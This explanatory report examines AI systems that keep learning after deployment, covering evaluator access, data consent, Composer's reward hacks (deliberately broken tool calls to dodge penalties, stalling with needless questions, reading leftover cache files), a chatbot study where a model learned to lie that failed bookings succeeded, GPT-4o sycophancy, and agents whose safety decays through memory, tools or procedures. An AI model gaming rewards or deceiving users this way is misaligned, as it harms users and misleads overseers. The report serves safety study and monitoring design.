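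An assessor who sees only the checkpoints that a developer selects can test how those versions behave, but needs access to the monitoring records to find out what the agent did between them. Assessors also need to know whom to call if they find something dangerous, and whether that person is required to stop the run.

On 16 November, OpenAI supplied some of the missing terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and includes protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of groups but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

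Another difficulty is that an evaluator may hesitate to recommend a long pause if it has a lot of money to lose. Constantin reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its embedded evaluator and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet.

### What limits cost

Strict limits slow research and use up computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to collect evidence about safety. OpenAI has the resources for this, but a small developer may be tempted to skip the monitoring and hope that its models are too weak to do much damage. That assumption is reasonable for some models, but somebody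 should test it first.

The more serious drawback is that a system may learn the wrong things in a world that is too safe or too simple. Suppose a company trains a customer service agent on simulated customers. The agent loses 1 point for asking a customer to clarify a request, because asking takes time, and 10 points for guessing wrongly. The designers wrote the simulated customers to be clear, so only 2% of them leave out something the agent needs to know.

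In the simulation, 2% of customers leave something out, and a wrong guess loses the agent 10 points. If the agent never asks and always guesses wrongly about those customers, it loses 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per conversation. If it always asks, it loses 1 point, so it learns never to ask. But perhaps 30% of real customers leave something out, because they are tired, in a hurry, or don't know which model of router they own. With these customers, an agent that never asks loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points per conversation, three times as much as if it always asked. More training in the same simulation would strengthen the habit, because the simulation rewards it.

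The designers can study real conversations and make the simulated customers vaguer, which will fix this mistake but won't reveal the next one. At some point, therefore, the agent has to work with real people, even though learning from live users brings its own problems. The sensible course is to relax one limit at a time. With the original figures, ten agents with real tools would cause one irreversible harm on average, compared with 100 for a thousand agents. If human approval catches nine dangerous actions in ten, the average for ten agents drops to 0.1. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a wrong refund, but not if it is an injury.

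OpenAI follows a similar order, moving its models from isolated research to staff use and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. Models in staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on monitoring than on isolation. Evidence from an offline environment can't fully support the decision to allow staff use, because a model that has never had access to live systems has had no chance to misuse them. OpenAI therefore tests models for attempts to get around restrictions before staff may use them, and continues to monitor them during staff use. Anyone reviewing the later decision to release a model should ask for the monitoring records as well as the test results.

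## Checking the data and rewards a system learns from

When a system trains on data from its own use, people decide which products collect data and which records to discard, but they don't pick each example, and the system's behaviour determines most of what there is to collect. If a coding assistant is bad at database work, programmers stop using it for that, and the next version has fewer database examples to learn from. Someone assembling a dataset by hand could notice this gap and fill it, but in a live product it looks like a lack of demand.

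When a system gathers its own data, each batch depends on the model trained on the previous one, so a reviewer can't approve the data after a single inspection. The reviewer has to check the whole process: where the data comes from, whether the developer is allowed to use it, what the reward measures, and how the system could raise that reward without doing the job. Composer, the coding model that Cursor retrains on live use, is the most useful public case because Cursor has described some of its failures as well as its results.

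### Where the data comes from

Cursor's five-hour cycle begins in the editor on the programmer's computer, which records how people respond to Composer's work. It ends with a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check whether anything has got significantly worse.

Jackson and colleagues work at this speed so that the model in training is the same, or very nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. A complaint about last month's Composer is evidence of how that version behaved, and training the current model on it can push a behaviour past the point where more of it helps. Every record should therefore include the number of the checkpoint that produced it, so that reviewers can tell which model people were reacting to.

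Cursor could train only in simulation, without live users, but programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then behaves differently.

Live data also has drawbacks. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training, explains that a simulator can give a model 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, while a real user provides only one. A single reaction carries little information, so each update needs a very large batch. Bad attempts also reach paying customers. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation first and goes live only when the model is already good. Cassano points out that people who dislike a model don't use it and give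 no feedback, so the data also over-represents people who are fairly content.

A reviewer should also ask what the developer removed. One of Composer's two reported reward hacks depended entirely on a filter, a step that seems harmless because it usually removes broken or useless records.

### Permission and personal data

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor does not train on the data of customers who switch on Privacy Mode. If they switch it off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editing actions and use them to train models. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), people with individual accounts can opt out of AI training in their settings, while accounts provided by companies and other organisations stay under separate agreements that rule out such training.

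An opt-out treats silence as permission, but silence is weak evidence that anyone agreed. The user may also have no right to agree for everyone in the data. A programmer who pastes an error report into a prompt may include the name and address of a customer who has never seen the opt-out setting. GitHub says it removes identifying details or combines data "when possible". A developer that trains on data from live use should take these steps before training, because afterwards it may be too late.

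Users' choices about whether to allow training on their code also affect the quality of the data. If banks and hospitals opt out while hobbyists keep the default setting that allows it, the model learns mostly from hobby projects. Its average reward could then rise for months without anyone knowing whether it had improved at the work where mistakes do the most harm.

The organisation that holds the data can change as well. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, as Cursor (2026) announced. On 9 September, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Cursor's clauses about training were the same as before the sale. A customer who had agreed to let a coding start-up use their data to improve its models was now dealing with part of a much larger company that trains general-purpose models. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data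 Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a potential problem that Cursor engineers found in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced a personal agent in August. An investigation doesn't prove that confidential data reached SpaceX improperly, but it shows why a developer needs a record of which data went into which training run, and under whose permission.

Deleting data that a model has trained on is even harder. Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to erase her data 30 days after a session that Composer trained on. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor would have produced 144 since then, each starting from the weights of the one before. Cursor could quickly delete the stored session, but the session would still influence the weights. Going back to the last checkpoint before the session would discard a month of learning from everyone else.

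Cursor could not exactly repeat the 144 updates without her data, however much computing power it had. During that month, other programmers were reacting to versions of Composer that had already learned from her session. A version not trained on it would have given some of them different suggestions, and nobody knows how they would have reacted. An approximate replay with the remaining data would be expensive and would still include other people's responses to a model that she had influenced. Further training to suppress what the model learned can leave the facts recoverable, as Hu and colleagues showed with postcodes.

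A waiting period before training would help people who change their minds. With a five-hour cycle, someone who has second thoughts the next morning may be too late to keep their data out of training. Holding the data for a week would give them time, but the model would then learn from reactions to week-old versions, which Cursor built the fast cycle to avoid. Users should know about this tradeoff before they agree. Cursor's overview explains how to stop the use of data for training but describes no way to remove what a model has already learned from it.

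### What Composer's reward measures

Cursor can't directly measure whether Composer has written good software, so it looks for indirect signs. It tried an updated Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users given the old one. With the new version, edits that stayed in the code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied messages from users fell 3.13%, and latency, the delay in responding, fell 10.3%.

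These are modest gains, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. Still, all three figures improved, which would be unlikely if the training were simply damaging the model. But each figure can improve without the model becoming more useful. An edit may stay because nobody read it rather than because it is good. A programmer who gives up and does the job by hand sends no dissatisfied message, and a model can respond faster by doing less.

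The first measure can rise while the product gets worse. Suppose programmers make 1,000 requests. Composer edits the code in 900 cases and 720 of the edits stay, a rate of 80%. A later version avoids the 200 riskiest edits, half of which would have stayed. It makes 700 edits and 620 stay, so the rate rises to almost 89%, but programmers get 100 fewer useful edits. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's result, but a reviewer should ask for both the share of edits that stayed and the share of all requests that ended in a useful edit.

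Outsiders can't check the reward in any detail. On the Sequoia podcast, Cassano would not describe the reward signal behind Composer 2. A company has obvious commercial reasons to withhold this, but an assessor with a duty of confidentiality ought to see the reward formula and every rule that decides which records count.

### How Composer raised its reward without doing the job

Composer learned to write broken tool calls, the requests it uses to read files or run commands, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which seems reasonable because a formatting error is weak evidence of whether the model can program. Composer therefore avoided the negative reward it would have received for failing.

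Broken calls can become more common on hard tasks without the system planning it, though Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate. Most proper attempts at a hard task fail, and training makes each failed attempt less likely. The filter removes broken calls before training can penalize them, so they take the place of proper attempts as those become rarer.

Suppose Composer succeeds on 72 of 80 easy tasks and 4 of 20 hard ones, for an overall success rate of 76%. It then starts breaking its tool calls on all the hard tasks, and the filter removes those 20. The developer now sees a success rate of 90% (72 of 80), even though users get four fewer finished tasks.

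Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example, the measured rate would then fall to 72%, so the trick would no longer help. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem. The number of discarded records would have been a useful warning sign, since a filter that suddenly removes far more than usual is either broken or being exploited.

The second hack was subtler because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But suppose an edit earns 1 point if it works and loses 1 if it fails, while a question earns 0. Any edit with less than an even chance of working has a negative average reward, so Composer scores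 higher on average by asking, even if the programmer has already explained everything.

Jackson and colleagues say that this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in their reward function, and that editing would have dropped steeply if they had left it alone. They caught the problem because they were tracking how often Composer edited code; the reward alone would have shown an improvement. They then changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, though they don't publish the new formula.

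### Whether real users make cheating harder

Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users complain when their software doesn't work, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

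That last statement is true, but it assumes the problem is already solved, since a reward hack is possible only where the reward fails to capture what users want. Cursor's own cases only partly support the rest of the argument. A programmer whose assistant sends a broken command will probably be annoyed, but the filter discarded the example, so the annoyance could not affect the reward. In the case of the clarifying questions, staff found the pattern through monitoring. Users provide useful evidence in both cases, but someone has to examine it separately from the reward.

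Users are a good check on failures that are visible, quick and unpleasant, such as code that won't run. A security flaw in code that runs perfectly gives them no such warning, so the edit that introduced it may stay in place for years and count as a success.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when users can't see that a task has failed. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller who was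 told the booking had succeeded would discover the error at the airport, long after rating the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues also simulated therapy-like conversations in which only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Such a small group barely affects the average rating, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

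Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment used a small model from 2024 and simulated users, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in real products. It does show that a model can learn to deceive from ratings alone, even when no attacker gives false feedback on purpose.

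Users can also reward a failure because they enjoy it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

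The A/B test failed as a safeguard. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about a day.

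This partly supports Cursor's argument, because within days, wider use exposed a problem the tests had missed. But the ratings had helped cause the problem, and millions of people may use a chatbot in those few days. At Cursor's pace, five days is enough for 24 new checkpoints, each trained on people's reactions to the last.

OpenAI has since made behaviour problems such as sycophancy a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with advice that people soon regret, but it won't help much with someone who becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot and remains satisfied for years.

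A better check uses evidence that neither the system nor the user's mood can easily change. For the booking assistant, that evidence is the airline's ticket records. For a coding assistant, a developer can pay independent programmers to review a random sample of finished work, including the logs of every tool call, and keep their verdicts out of the reward. If users' ratings rise while the reviewers' verdicts don't improve, the model has probably learned to please people instead of helping them.

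### Feedback loops that change the users

A system can also raise its score by changing who uses it. Suppose a news service has 1,000 readers, and its model predicts which article each will click. Half read only about sport, and the model predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half have broad interests, and it gets 60% right, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If the model fills the front page with sport and 400 of the broader readers leave, its accuracy rises to 85%, because (500 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6) / 600 = 0.85, even though it predicts each group's clicks no better than before.

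*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. The change can be beneficial, as when a good collision alarm alters its own data by preventing collisions. But the news service, which was meant to improve its predictions about readers, made the readers easier to predict.

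The effect may stay small if the model learns only from immediate clicks, because it then gets no credit for having driven someone away last week. Krueger and colleagues tested how easily this protection disappears. They set up a simple task in which a bad prediction now made later predictions easier. Models trained in the ordinary way didn't learn to exploit this. The researchers then trained a group of models side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. They scored the models the same way as before, but large groups often learned to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later, because the selection favoured models that had already made their own task easier.

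In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in models with accuracy above 60%. The simulation was a toy world where recommendations changed readers by design, so the sizes of these effects mean little. The mechanism still matters for any company that runs several versions for a month and keeps the one with the best figures, because that version may be the one that changed its users most.

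Krueger and colleagues tried moving the models between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. An operator can at least measure the effect by keeping a random group of users on a version that doesn't learn, then comparing how the two groups' habits change and how many people in each stop using the service.

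Researchers call a forecast that changes what it predicts performative. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a video platform that shows a video more prominently when its model predicts that people will watch it for longer. In a simplified form, let q be the minutes people would watch because of the video itself, pₜ the prediction of version t, and β the extra minutes that each predicted minute causes. The next version learns to predict

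pₜ₊₁ = q + βpₜ.

Suppose q is 2, β is 0.5 and the first prediction is 2 minutes. Later versions predict 3, 3.5 and 3.75 minutes, approaching 4. A prediction of 4 is exactly right and passes an accuracy test, although half of the viewing comes from the platform's own promotion. If β is 1.2, the predictions are 2, 4.4 and 7.28, and they keep growing.

Work on performative prediction since 2020 had shown that retraining settles down when a model's influence on its data is small enough. Hardt proves that it can also settle when the influence is large, if training penalises large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the rule becomes

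pₜ₊₁ = (q + βpₜ) / (1 + δ),

and for any positive β it settles as long as β is less than 1 + δ. The final prediction is q / (1 + δ − β). If β is the same for every video, this keeps them in the order of their own appeal, which is a reassuring result for anyone who expects feedback loops always to run out of control.

The ranking can still be wrong when promotion affects some videos more than others, which Hardt's equations also cover. Without a penalty, a video with q = 3 and β = 0.2 settles at 3.75 minutes. A video with q = 2 and β = 0.6, perhaps because it plays automatically, settles at 5 minutes and ranks higher, although people would choose to watch it less. Even q measures only what people would watch without the model's influence, and some of that may be habit they would prefer to break.

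Operators can also use Hardt's equations to estimate β by dividing the second change in the prediction by the first. In the first example, the prediction rose by 1 minute and then by 0.5, so β is 0.5. With a penalty, the operator multiplies that ratio by 1 + δ. The estimate needs only three successive versions, but it assumes that viewers' tastes and the strength of the feedback stay steady. Otherwise, the ratio mixes changes in them with the model's influence.

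### Tasks that a model sets itself

Some developers let a model invent the tasks it trains on, which avoids most problems with users' data and ratings. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both wrote programming puzzles and solved them. In some puzzles, the model wrote a short program and an input, and ordinary software ran the program to get the correct output. The model then had to work out the output without running the program. In others, it had to find a suitable input or reconstruct the program.

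The solver earned a reward for correct answers. The puzzle-writer earned a reward according to s, the solver's average success over several attempts:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A puzzle earns 0.25 if the solver gets six of eight attempts right and 0.875 if it gets one right. Puzzles that the solver always or never solves earn nothing, because it learns little from them.

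On combined mathematics and coding tests, the resulting model scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-selected problems. Practice on self-generated coding puzzles also raised the mathematics scores of two seven-billion-weight versions by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from large amounts of text and code, so questions remain about where that material came from.

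Zhao and colleagues intend the puzzle reward to favour moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest rewards to puzzles that the solver almost never gets right. Suppose a puzzle asks for the last digit of a very long calculation, and the solver can only guess, with about one chance in ten of being right. If one of its eight guesses is correct, the puzzle receives a reward of 0.875, although the solver has learned nothing useful. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of the puzzles with the highest rewards, since each may be a very good exercise or one that the solver got right only by luck.

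Even a reliable checker covers only what its designers built it to check. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, using software that ran programs and verified their outputs. The model occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". The software could not check that reasoning, so separate tests are needed to find out whether such training weakens safe behaviour.

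Cursor uses artificial tasks on a much larger scale. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many of these tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests determine the reward, so nobody has to grade the work.

Composer found answers that the removal had left behind. In one case, a forgotten cache file still held a description of the deleted function, and Composer worked out the file's format and read it. In another, it took apart compiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Both tricks let the model pass without practising the skill that the task was meant to teach. The tests could not detect this because the rebuilt features worked. Cursor found both cases with AI monitoring agents that examined how Composer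 had reached its answers.

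## Testing whether learning has weakened safe behaviour

Learning can weaken a system's safe behaviour even when the work is harmless, the data is good and the reward is sound. To check for this, testers give the system the same safety tests before and after it learns. They usually report its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, and the attack success rate, the share it successfully carries out. The two rates needn't add up to 100%, since a system can agree to write a virus and then write one that doesn't work.

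In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in the weights, memory, tools and working procedure of agents, the four parts that can change, and found some in each. But the strength of the evidence varies a lot, and the two experiments on tools have no measurements from before the change to compare with.

### When the weights change

Shao and colleagues tested four models trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model writes its own programming puzzles and solves them. They gave each model, and the model it had been trained from, the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had another model judge the answers. The share of safe answers fell in all four, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models specialise in programming, so the researchers also gave them 160 requests for malicious code. One refused 50 of these before the training and 1 afterwards,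 and the other refused 52 before and 8 afterwards.

To see when safety declined, the researchers repeated the training on two models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. Safety fell gradually over the whole run, so there was no single bad step for a developer to undo.

These models had little safety to lose because they were base models, which haven't yet had the safety training that a released chatbot gets. The smaller one already answered 36% of the HarmBench requests unsafely. The result for a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights is more worrying, because that model had been through safety training and also became less safe after learning from machine-generated planning tasks.

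SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly hard tasks, also became less safe. In 140 tests, the share of tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. After practice, it carried out instructions of a kind it had previously refused, such as adding a horrific picture to an ordinary video to frighten viewers. It also became worse at avoiding phishing websites, where its unsafe rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though each category had only about 14 tests.

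### When only the memory changes

The largest loss of safe behaviour came from a coding agent whose weights never changed. It ran on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, and spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software repairs, writing down strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the notes and 54.4% with them. The number of successful attacks rose from 1 (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%).

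However, besides changing the notes, the second test used a longer prompt that told the agent to draw on strategies from earlier successful tasks. This experiment alone can't show whether the lessons or the extra text caused the damage.

In another experiment, one language model played both a customer service agent and its customers for 100 rounds. The agent's memory held past cases, their ratings, and how often each kind of action had succeeded. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

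A single case could change how an agent behaves. Suppose its memory shows that explaining the rules succeeded 30 times out of 50, and that a refund succeeded the only time the agent tried it. If the agent picks the action with the highest success rate, it will now choose refunds, because their rate is 100% and the rate for explaining the rules is 60%.

The exact timing is less reliable because there were only ten test requests, so a single answer changes the result by ten percentage points. It is also unclear what the simulated customers were rewarding, because the rating prompt printed in the paper is for a different case, in which the customer gives high marks only to a seller who lies about a drone.

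Shao and colleagues tested the same weakness more widely with 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received six memories of past experiences before answering. They chose the unsafe action 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked well in its memories. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the test shows that misleading memories can make a good model act unsafely, but it doesn't measure how often real agents build up such memories.

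*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because its agents gathered their own experience, all of it from harmless tasks. The researchers tested seven models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two sets of harmful web tasks and one of harmful household tasks. Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, by 6 to 14 points on one web set (BrowserART), 2 to 7 points on the other and 3 to 12 points on the household set.

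They also let agents keep adding notes as they did harmless work, and tested them every 20 steps. Attack success rose early and stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and runs of up to 800 steps showed no recovery.

Zhao and colleagues then ran the comparison missing from the coding experiment. They removed the stored experience and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same amount. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART:

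| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the experience must account for most of the rise. Claude's five-point rise could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why every model moved in the same direction.

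### New tools and new procedures

Shao and colleagues tested tools by giving agents two related jobs in a row. The first might be to unpack an archive into a folder, for which the agent could write a reusable tool. In the second, the archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. Across 25 such pairs and eight models, agents did the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a check that the new job needed.

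These agents might have written equally unsafe code for the second job if they had never done the first, so the experiment shows that they write unsafe code but not that learning caused it. Learning still makes the problem more serious, because an agent now keeps faulty scripts for reuse that it would once have thrown away.

The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The best model declined only 7.28% of the samples. But the researchers hadn't mentioned safety in the instructions, and had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description. When they asked for a safety check, the same model declined 69.0%. Most of its failures therefore came from not checking, although it still missed almost a third of the samples when asked to check.

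The experiment on working procedures began with an agent that wrote one answer to each programming problem. A program then searched for a better procedure over 20 rounds and settled on one in which the agent wrote three answers and chose the best. After this seemingly harmless improvement, the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

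Choosing among three answers may explain most of this. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step prefers any code to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three answers are refusals. That would happen 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Real answers to the same request are not independent, so the match is partly luck. Still, giving a model three tries can make it much less safe even if each answer is as likely to be a refusal as before.

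### Assistants built on 2026 models

Many of these models are now old, but *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer ones: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Each ran a personal assistant that had access to the emails, calendar, health records and bank details of a fictional woman, Alice Chen. In each of 48 task sequences, the assistant first did ordinary jobs and could revise one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. It then took safety tests with learning switched off. An otherwise identical assistant that could not revise itself took the same tests.

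In one case, Grok 4.3 had prepared some insurance forms and written itself a permanent rule to include full member numbers in all such paperwork. Alice later asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and her request also asked for member numbers and banking details. Grok included her insurance details, bank account number and balance in the message, so it was partly following her instructions. The twin received the same request and kept the details private.

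Overall, the learning assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their twins failed none. This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the twins' perfect score results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They used a search that rewrote each test up to five times to find versions that the learning assistant failed and its twin passed.

A fairer count includes every version that the search tried. The learning assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins 833 (24%). Even this probably overstates the difference, because the search was directed towards cases where learning did harm. In 242 attempts, only the twin failed. Learning also raised the share of tasks completed in the selected tests from 35.7% to 47.2%, so operators have a reason to want it.

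Changes to tools caused failures most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to standing instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One tool that had always hidden private details began doing so only on request. Kimi K2.5 failed about twice as often as GPT 5.6 Luna (60.8% against 30.0%), but Kimi also wrote the revised tests and judged all the answers. A check of 70 safety judgements against human ones found two errors, so the judging itself seems reasonably sound.

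All three studies rely on automated judges, which is a weakness. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o scored the attacks and was also one of the models tested. A judge that is equally strict before and after learning does little to distort the comparison. But learned notes tend to make answers longer and more detailed, and a judge may rate them as more dangerous for that reason alone.

None of the three studies includes Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which Ou found were the first models to improve substantially with practice at a board game. A model that makes better use of its notes might also pick up more bad habits from them, or it might be better at seeing when a note doesn't apply.

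### Why harmless work can make a system less safe

Catastrophic forgetting is the obvious explanation when an agent loses safe behaviour after its weights change. It can't explain the losses caused by notes the agent saved in memory, because the weights stayed the same and removing the notes restores the original agent.

Zhao and colleagues think the notes make a model more inclined to carry tasks out, because a record of successful work contains many steps to take and almost nothing about when to stop. They classified the cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one by cause. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, 45% of these cases involved steps that had been harmless in the original task but were dangerous in the new one, and another 50% involved general instructions for getting things done.

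Two further results support this account. Giving GPT-4o a larger number of harmless notes at once made it less safe, as one would expect if each note makes the model more likely to act. Notes about refusing harmful requests made it safer. The researchers also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3-32B. They found that the stored experience kept a strong influence throughout the network, while extra instructions of the same length lost theirs in the later layers. This shows that the model uses its notes, but not that the notes cause the harm.

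In the remaining cases, the agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't produce output in the right format, and the notes taught it how. This accounted for 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART but 38.9% of Claude's in the household tests. Such an agent has become more dangerous without becoming less cautious. Testers can detect this by counting refusals and failed attempts separately, and they should not rate an agent as safe if it was failing rather than refusing.

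The refund agent seems to have learned a shortcut, an action that earned good ratings whether or not it was right. A general habit of finishing tasks should grow with any record of completed work, while a shortcut depends on the ratings and can appear after a single event. The sudden collapse fits a shortcut, and the rise that Zhao and colleagues measured after harmless tasks fits a habit. To tell the two apart, a tester could shuffle the ratings and leave the agent's past cases unchanged. If the agent still handed out refunds, the ratings would not be the cause.

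When learning changes the weights, forgetting and habit are much harder to tell apart, because training on puzzles that reward only finished code could cause both. The programming models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code but lost only six or seven points on HarmBench, which suggests a habit tied to the kind of work they had practised. But the two losses aren't directly comparable, because the code test counted only refusals as safe, while HarmBench also counts failed attempts. A better experiment would train one copy of a model on ordinary puzzles and another on a set that includes some puzzles it should decline. If the second copy still refused harmful requests on unrelated subjects such as weapons, habit would be the more likely cause.

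### Simple remedies

Shao and colleagues tried a cheap remedy for each kind of loss. In all three before-and-after cases it helped, and in none did it bring back the original level of safety:

| What changed | Remedy | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (safe answers on HarmBench) | Short safety training afterwards | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (refusals of malicious code) | Telling the agent that memories are for reference only | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
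| Working procedure (refusals of malicious code) | Telling the selection step to consider safety | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The safety training recovered most of what the model had lost, although the gain was only 13 answers out of 400. The instruction about memories recovered little more than a quarter of the loss. The instruction also cut the share of unsafe choices in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, still far too many for an agent that handles medicine or money. For new tools, Shao and colleagues recommend scanning the code before an agent saves it and checking the tool again when the agent uses it for a different job, but they didn't test this.

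Another approach is to store refusals alongside successes. Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. When the memory recorded only that the agent had carried out the harmful tasks, attack success kept rising. When it included refusals, most of the rise disappeared, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. A tester who measured only attacks would have missed that drop, so every safety test of a learning system needs to include ordinary requests that the system should accept.

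Operators can also monitor what a model writes while it reasons. Das and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 assistants that had learned made more unsupported claims in their reasoning, and more often noted a safety limit and then overrode it. They built a monitor from these signs. On examples it had not been trained on, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

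The monitor caught about 90% of the failures due to memory or standing instructions but only 54.8% of those due to tools. The model's reasoning can show no sign of a problem if the fault is inside a tool it calls. The method also needs the full reasoning text, which Grok 4.3 keeps encrypted and GPT 5.6 Luna only summarises.

### Guards that learn

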